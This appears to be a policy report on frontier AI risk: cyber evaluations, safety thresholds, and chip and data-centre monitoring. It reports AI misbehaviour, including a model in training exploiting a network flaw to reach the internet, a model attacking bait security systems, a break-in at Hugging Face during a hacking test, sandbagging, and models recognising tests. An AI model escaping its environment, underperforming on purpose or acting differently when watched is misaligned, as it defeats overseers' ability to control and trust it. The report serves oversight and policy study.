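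OpenAI responded to this finding by restricting access, but it did not stop training. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but still held back some smaller ones. The release began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers, and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking features at first.

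OpenAI also tested how well Astra resisted attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also screens requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

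The first warning came 27 days before the release, which was long enough for a company that controlled its own product to respond. The trigger was less effective as a constraint, because OpenAI worked out what protection would be sufficient only after the warning, and then judged for itself that it had provided it.

Events later in the year affected training more than the Critical finding did. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

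### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic once pledged to pause development of any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is reasonable, since a pause by one company prevents little misuse if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. But under the new policy, Anthropic can no longer determine what it must do from its own test results alone. It also has to know how capable its rivals' models are, including unreleased models that it can't test. A company in a close race will rarely have to pause, because it will seldom be sure that it has a significant lead.

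The policy still allowed Anthropic to restrict a release, and six weeks later it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of test results. OpenAI's framework also lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep stricter safeguards than that developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

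### Tests that fall behind the models

A trigger also depends on a test that can still measure the newest models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Data on ordinary software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start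 of faster growth.

UK AISI also had trouble measuring recent models. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, so the test could show that the model had passed that level but not by how much. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

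Simulated networks, which UK AISI calls cyber ranges, are harder. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

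UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. The increase from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but the first success on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement. A developer that tests one version of a model and releases a later one may therefore be relying on an outdated result.

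#### Zero Energy

UK AISI built a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The attacker has to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research part of the network, and the builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

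UK AISI published the results on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security, and the numbers of runs come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

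The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions.

Those conditions helped the models. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder, one of Windows' main password protections was off, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer servers, although they had no login credentials.

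The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network once they have a foothold inside it, but weak evidence about whether they can get that foothold or avoid alert defenders. The NCSC still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own, because many are less well protected than the simulated company.

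Building the range took five months, and a model solved it the first time UK AISI used it, according to a blog post by the institute quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in that time. A testing body therefore has to design tests for models much more capable than those it can test when the work begins.

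UK AISI followed the trends in AI capabilities closely and raised its forecasts throughout 2026, but the models still advanced faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, from an organisation of leading developers, argues that the newest capabilities should not have surprised anyone who followed the trends. This is right about the direction of progress but too confident about dates.

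### How much margin to leave

If the length of task a model can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the *T* months between two tests. With *d* = 4.7, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 (2^(3/4.7)) between tests three months apart and about 2.4 (2^(6/4.7)) between tests six months apart. A model that scores just below the danger level on one test could be well above it by the next.

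The alarm must therefore go off earlier. Suppose a government decides that a model needs strict controls once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert *H* hours. If controls take *L* months to put in place, and the model can really do tasks *u* times as long as the tests suggest, preparation should start at a measured length of

*H* / (*u* × 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*)).

The table sets *H* at 20 hours. It sets *L* at one month, which is about what OpenAI needed in August, and *u* at two, which is only an illustration.

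| What the margin allows for | Alarm level with tests every 3 months | Alarm level with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 12.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Growth, and one month to prepare | 11.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Growth, one month, and tests that show half the true length | 5.5 hours | 3.6 hours |

An outdated trend can remove the margin. A developer that still assumed a doubling time of eight months and tested every six months would set its first alarm at 11.9 hours instead of 8.3. If a model scored just below that but progress followed the 4.7-month trend, it would reach 20 hours after three and a half months, and nobody would know until the next test two and a half months later.

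The formula assumes smooth growth, but abilities often jump with a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt at "Zero Energy", while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed it in every uninterrupted run. Testing every three months could have failed to detect that jump until after the release. A developer would do better to test at set points during training and whenever it gives the model important new tools, with tests at fixed dates only as a backup.

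Scores that record partial progress also give more warning than pass-or-fail results. On "The Last Ones", the average number of steps completed rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview. No model had completed the whole attack before Mythos Preview, but someone counting steps could have seen that a complete attack was getting close.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is unable, because the testers may not have brought the ability out. Efforts to bring it out, called elicitation, include giving the model good tools, letting it work for longer, and removing its tendency to refuse. OpenAI's framework requires these steps but still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because outsiders may later find better methods.

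Testers also stop when they run out of time or money. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated networks. Performance rose with inference compute and showed no sign of levelling off. A successful run of "Zero Energy" costs a few hundred dollars at most, so a criminal group could easily afford dozens of attempts and pay a skilled person to guide them.

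Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that evaluations can establish that a model has at least a certain ability, and can assess some misuse risks if the testers work hard enough. They also argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably predict what future models will do, or robustly assess the dangers of AI acting on its own.

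The exception for misuse makes sense when testers have more skill, time and access than the attackers they are worried about. If a skilled team can't get a hosted model to help with an attack even with its safeguards switched off, a lone criminal who must also get around those safeguards probably can't either. The comparison is much weaker for an open-weight model, because thousands of people can spend years after the test retraining it and building tools for it.

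#### Models that recognise a test

A model might also deliberately do badly on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but by October 2025 it had seen no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. If a model does sandbag, OpenAI's framework requires the company to either find a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

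A model's ability to recognise a test matters even more when testers want to know what it will choose to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Better training may explain the difference, but so could Astra recognising the bait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats "metagaming" during tests and training as a separate problem to examine.

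The difficulty is smaller for misuse. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't produce a working attack without the ability to build one. So high scores are trustworthy even if the model knows it is being tested, provided it hasn't seen the answers or found a way to cheat.

### Abilities that exist before the test

Most evaluations take place shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. During that time, a spy could steal the weights or an employee could misuse the model before the results are known. Tests on the finished model therefore come too late to help the developer decide how well to protect it during training.

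OpenAI's framework partly covers this. It can require tests during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, and it applies to AI agents used only by employees if those agents are much more capable than earlier ones. But before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored only the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, rather than every run in which a model could use tools. The break-in happened during a hacking test, so the evaluation itself caused harm.

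The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It trains frontier models without live access to the internet. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. These measures shorten the time between detecting a problem and responding to it, but they work only if the problem is detected. If a developer expects a large jump in ability, it would be safer to protect the weights as if the model had already crossed the threshold, then relax the protection if tests show it hasn't.

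### From a score to an attack

Experts can disagree about what the same model's abilities mean for real systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra could attack many well-protected systems without help. Irregular agreed in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks could pose a meaningful risk. But the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

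Irregular's scores for individual skills suggest where a real attack might still fail. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly better at evasion, where Sol had scored 51%. Astra's weakness at evasion still gives organisations a chance to stop an attack, but only if they watch their networks.

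In biology, the gap between a test and real harm is greater because an attacker has to do laboratory work. UK AISI found that AI helps novices write feasible procedures for recovering a virus, increasing their odds of doing so 4.7-fold (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9), and had some of the procedures checked in a laboratory. The finding is well supported, but it covers only what the novices wrote.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

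These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they helped a few people who were already close to succeeding. Those are the people a government should worry about most.

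By contrast, UK AISI's own laboratory studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with the help of a language model, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two results can both be true, because the institute's finding is that novices can succeed, while the trial measured how much more often they do so than people with the internet alone.

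Whether a biology alarm goes off therefore depends on the choice of test. The models of 2025 would have set off an alarm based on written procedures, but not one based on the randomised trial. Developers can run the written test on every new model within days, whereas a laboratory trial takes months because novices must be recruited and supervised, and newer models are already in use by the time it has results. A sensible arrangement would use the written test as the early alarm and periodic laboratory trials to check how well written scores predict what novices can do in practice.

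### False alarms and missed ones

A lower alarm level catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work at first, including work by defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Unnecessary restrictions on the best tool hurt software maintainers who have thousands of flaws to repair.

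Missing a dangerous model usually costs more than taking an unnecessary precaution. If a precaution costs *C* and failing to act on a dangerous model would cost *M* on average, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *C*/*M*. Suppose restricting access for a month costs $1 billion, and releasing a dangerous model without that restriction carries a 5% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. Then *M* is $10 billion, and the developer should restrict access if it thinks the model is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. This assumes that the restriction would prevent the attack.

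The figures are invented, but the reasoning supports acting on a finding like "cannot rule out" without waiting for proof. The case for halting training is weaker, because a halt costs far more. If stopping a large run cost $5 billion and offered the same protection, the developer would need to be at least 50% sure. It makes sense to respond to weak evidence with further tests, closer monitoring and stronger protection for the weights, and to halt training only if the evidence is stronger or the developer can't make continued training secure. OpenAI's response in August roughly followed this pattern.

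A restriction is also easier to reverse than a release. OpenAI could limit Astra's hacking features to a few testers and then admit more defenders as it learned how well the safeguards worked. If it had started with open access and found a serious problem, attackers might already have used the model to find flaws, and they would still know about those flaws after losing access. But if there were too many false alarms, officials and companies would learn to ignore them.

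### Controlling the next model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, whatever later tests find. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI. The two institutes therefore had at most 11 days in which a worrying result could have led Moonshot to withhold the weights, and they had no power to force it to do so.

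A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, but by then customers will have built products on it and will object. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy" between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The public learned the result two weeks later. Even if UK AISI told OpenAI at once, the company had only a few days to change its plans.

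Stopping the next model is easier. It has no users yet, nobody outside the company has a copy, and its training depends on thousands of chips that the developer or its cloud provider can switch to other work. OpenAI held back its largest run in August until it had met new requirements. A government could similarly require a developer whose latest model had crossed a threshold to show adequate security before starting a larger run. The SAFE AI draft would give CAISI a similar power.

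Such a rule would need to rely on uncertain forecasts. Tests of today's model can't establish what the next one will do, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on "Zero Energy" shows. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by approving a run in stages, requiring a test at each stage and halting the run if the score rose faster than expected. The developer would lose some time on each test, but far less than if it had to abandon a finished model.

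The rule would also apply only to developers the government can regulate. OpenAI's finding about Astra did not require other companies to slow down, and a developer abroad could train an equally capable model without testing it or telling anyone, so evaluators wouldn't know to examine it.

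## What monitoring of chips and data centres can show

Evaluators can test only the models they know about. Officials who can see the records of companies that sell chips, deliver power or rent out data centres could often learn who was training a large model months before there was anything to test. They would learn much less from these records about the misuse of a finished model.

### What a cloud provider can see

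Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that these providers help regulators, much as banks help to detect money laundering. A provider would keep records of its largest customers, compare them with what the customers tell the government, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied published privacy policies to find out what providers can observe.

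| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can reveal | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles training | Partly, at a cost in speed |
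| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | A closer count of operations | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and model | No | What the customer is building | |

The billing records are enough for a rough estimate of training compute. If a customer rents *n* chips for *t* seconds, each chip can perform *s* operations a second, and the customer uses a fraction *u* of that speed, the total is

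*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*.

For example, a customer who rented 40,000 H100s for 90 days could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If the customer achieved 30% of that, the total would fall just below California's threshold of 10^26, and at 50% it would be well above. A provider can't distinguish these cases from the bill alone. Each chip has counters that record how many instructions it has executed, and a provider without access to them can estimate activity from power use or network traffic. Even an exact total wouldn't show whether the customer had trained one very large model or several small ones.

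A provider can look for signs of a frontier training run in the pattern of work on its chips. According to Heim and colleagues, such a run should keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges between them and little outside traffic. Using records of more than 3,000 computing jobs, researchers have trained classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so classifying workloads in a commercial data centre would probably be harder.

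An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when unreported training runs are rare. Suppose that ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are unreported training runs, and that a classifier misjudges 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the unreported runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. A provider could reasonably ask a customer to explain a flagged job, but it should have more evidence before it reports anyone.

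The patterns change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many attempts at each task, so part of a training run now looks like inference. Customers could also disguise a run, but usually only by slowing it down, which is expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. Spreading training over many small sites makes all of this monitoring less effective.

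Governments can learn about data centres without a provider's help, because electricity companies already meter large sites and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 40,000 of them draw up to 28 megawatts, not counting cooling. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulations and financial models can use power in much the same way as AI training. It found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

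Monitoring through cloud providers has a larger gap, because many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the company that owns them. The provider has little reason to report its own AI team or a partner whose success it profits from. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in these cases.

President Biden's 2023 order required the owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. The requirement applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. It would not have covered the 40,000-chip cluster in the example above, which could reach California's training threshold in three months.

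### Establishing who the customer is

A record of chip-hours is of little use if the account is in a shell company's name. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that providers check the identity of any customer whose use approaches a set amount of compute. The customer would supply its registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers and keep watching the account, in case the customer later bought much more compute than its stated project needed.

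Providers would report some customers to the government. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear sources of funding, close links to a country of concern, and requests for far more compute than today's leading models needed. The export rule of November 2026 relies on similar ownership checks, but only to find companies from certain countries. A general scheme would also cover domestic start-ups and customers from allied countries.

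For a government that wants control, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese companies' use of American cloud services, which they thought would push those companies towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor.

The customer's stated purpose is the weakest part of the scheme. A provider can ask what the chips are for, but it normally can't look at the customer's code or data to check the answer. It has to rely on how the customer connects the chips and how long the customer uses them.

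Banking also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

Egan and Heim's scheme covers training but not inference. They accept that it would also miss smaller models, including some that could help with biological or chemical weapons.

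### Checking what a developer declares

Companies and governments may lie about their training runs, so an agreement between rivals needs stronger evidence than a customer's word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper, examine how governments could check rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. A developer would declare its large clusters and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

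- the declared training took place as described
- the resulting models obey the rules
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- nobody has a large cluster that is missing from the declarations.

A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of discovering a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful violator would hide a cluster. The chance of catching them would then be about 30%, and better tests of declared models would hardly change it.

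Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for each check. They describe six, of which three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, together they would detect it 87.5% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because a government that can hide a project from its own engineers may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

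For the first check, the developer could save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training and record the data used in between. An inspector would repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check whether each result matched the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one false one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that would be only 0.6% of the work. But the two sides would need a computer that both trusted, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the method as still needing research.

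Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues expect developers could get around the technical methods until there has been much more research. Even a perfect check would confirm only that a developer had followed a technical rule, such as a limit on training compute, and somebody would still have to show that the rule reduced the danger.

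### Locating chips

A government that controls chip exports also wants to know where the chips go. One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no more than 300,000 × *t*/2 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be busy.

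Nvidia's H100 already has hardware that could sign such messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the whole system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. According to the paper, a software version is likely in the near term, but one that could withstand determined tampering needs more research.

The Chip Security Act would require chip tracking, which could rely on inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,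 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Some of the technology is already on sale. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can show which country each chip is in. Nvidia has not said whether it would work against smugglers, who would have good reason not to install it. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found signals from chips to be the cheapest of the bill's three options.

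In November the Trump administration was discussing the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But the annual defence bill, which is due to include them, has passed every year for half a century, Eastland notes.

If the Act becomes law, it will help officials find smuggled chips but won't let them switch those chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. A location check also can't identify who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia passes the check even when a company in Beijing is renting it, so governments would still need providers to check their customers.

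### Counting operations on the chip

A chip could also keep a reliable count of its own operations, so inspectors would not have to rely on a provider's records. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might be able to alter the readings. A more secure design adds a second processor in a sealed case. This processor would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and would erase its secret keys if somebody opened the case.

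Nobody has built a working version for this purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting the new chips into enough data centres would take another four years. If work began now, the counts would become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, without the counters.

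The taxonomy in the same paper covers 20 mechanisms. The table gives its ratings for those that matter most here.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, trade data on chip sales, physical inspection, classifying the work of customers who cooperate |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, a registry of chips, location checks in software, classifying work that customers try to disguise |
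| Needs research | Secure counting of operations on the chip, repeating parts of a training run, confidential proofs about what a developer trained |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

Most monitoring methods governments can use today work best when the company being monitored cooperates, or at least obeys the law. These methods would suit a national reporting requirement much better than a treaty that caps AI training, which would have to work against a government determined to cheat.

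### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Customer checks collect information about people as well as companies. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity documents of owners and key staff. Foreign customers may fear that the information will reach another country's spies. In 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, and could limit reports to cases where they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

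Developers have as much reason to worry about their trade secrets. Full verification requires a developer to declare its model's parameters, training code and data, which are what a rival or foreign state would most like to steal. A leak could also give a dangerous model to the people the monitoring is meant to stop. Confidential computing, in which hardware runs an agreed test on secret data and releases only the result, might solve this. UK AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit. But Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break the current versions.

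Cost could be just as serious an obstacle. In 2022 financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Checks on compute should cost far less, because only a few customers rent tens of thousands of chips. If a thorough check cost $100,000, it would add 0.1% to the price of a $100 million training run. The technical methods would be much more expensive, since they need special sensors, trusted computers and perhaps new chips. Large cloud companies could afford this more easily than small ones, and customers might move to countries with fewer rules.

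Heim et al. and Baker et al. concentrate on the largest users because a narrow scheme reduces all three problems. However, such a scheme does not cover most misuse.

### What $10,000 of inference buys

For its July tests on simulated company networks, AISI worked out the cost of an attempt that used 100 million tokens.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 118 |
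| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,400 |

AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ. The attempts also differed in quality, because V4-Pro got less far into the network than the others. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

A cheaper model can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. An Opus attempt costs about 71 times as much as a V4-Pro attempt, so V4-Pro would produce about as many successes for the same money even if its success rate were 71 times lower. More attempts don't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, because it will then fail every time. Failed attempts are also riskier in a real attack than in a simulation, since each one may alert the defenders.

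Suppose a government could enforce a limit of eight H100s for anyone without a licence. By the earlier estimate, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP with a model the size of Beam. Eight H100s working at a tenth of their full speed could make about 14 attempts a day, or about 400 a month. The limit would stop a criminal group from attacking thousands of organisations at once, but a patient attacker could still try to break into one hospital. Limits on deployment compute may therefore restrict the scale of misuse but do little to prevent individual attacks.

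The same is true of biology, where an attacker may need even less. A million tokens, which cost 85 cents at the Opus rate, are enough for a very long series of questions about a laboratory procedure.

This conclusion could fail for tasks that need an enormous amount of inference. If inventing a new kind of attack took 10,000 times as many tokens as one of AISI's attempts, eight H100s would need about two years, and defenders might have fixed the flaw by then. A limit on chips would then determine who could carry out the attack at all. Such tasks are plausible because models' results on simulated attacks keep improving as they use more inference compute. But better algorithms would gradually weaken the protection that a chip limit provides, and even "Zero Energy" cost only a few hundred dollars in inference.

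### Who can see what people do with a model

The developer of a hosted model can see what users ask and how the model responds. This is the only kind of routine monitoring that can detect one person planning one attack, but the content can be ambiguous. For example, a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from a criminal as from the program's maintainer, so the developer may also need to know who the user is.

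A compute provider mostly sees how much computing power each customer uses, so someone misusing GLM-5.2 on eight chips looks much like a small company running a customer-service chatbot. The provider could notice a customer suddenly using thousands of chips to run many copies of a model, which might indicate mass fraud or a large hacking campaign. Even then, it would have to ask the customer what the copies were doing.

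Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers could screen requests as the developers of closed models do, and a law could require it. Screening would stop careless attackers, but others could download the weights and run them privately, where neither a developer nor a compute provider can see how they are used. Eight H100s draw less than six kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles, so the electricity bill would not reveal this use either.

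In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how models are run. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that is itself running the model. A second reviewer rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari, so the individual ratings are somewhat uncertain.

Compute thresholds do not cover inference. Strict monitoring of inference would be more intrusive than any check on training, because officials or companies would have to examine what millions of people ask a model, while checks on training involve a few large companies.

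### Finding models that nobody has tested

Monitoring does most to prevent misuse when it reveals models that evaluators haven't seen. If a provider's records show that a customer used 40,000 H100s for 90 days, and no developer has told the government about a new model, officials know whom to ask. The customer may have run thousands of small experiments, abandoned a failed run, or trained a powerful model that it uses only internally, like the unreleased one behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials could not have learned from chip-hours what that model was doing, but they could have learned that somebody was training a model large enough to test.

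The same records could give evaluators more time with foreign models. UK AISI and CAISI had at most 11 days with Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. If the data centre in Thailand where Moonshot reportedly trained K3 had been required to report large training runs, the two institutes could have asked Moonshot for early access during training. Moonshot could have refused, but governments would at least have known that a large new model was coming.

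Monitoring chips and data centres works less well for models that need little new compute, such as GLM-5.3 or a small biology model. Officials may not hear of such a model until its developer publishes it, unless the law requires a short test before release.
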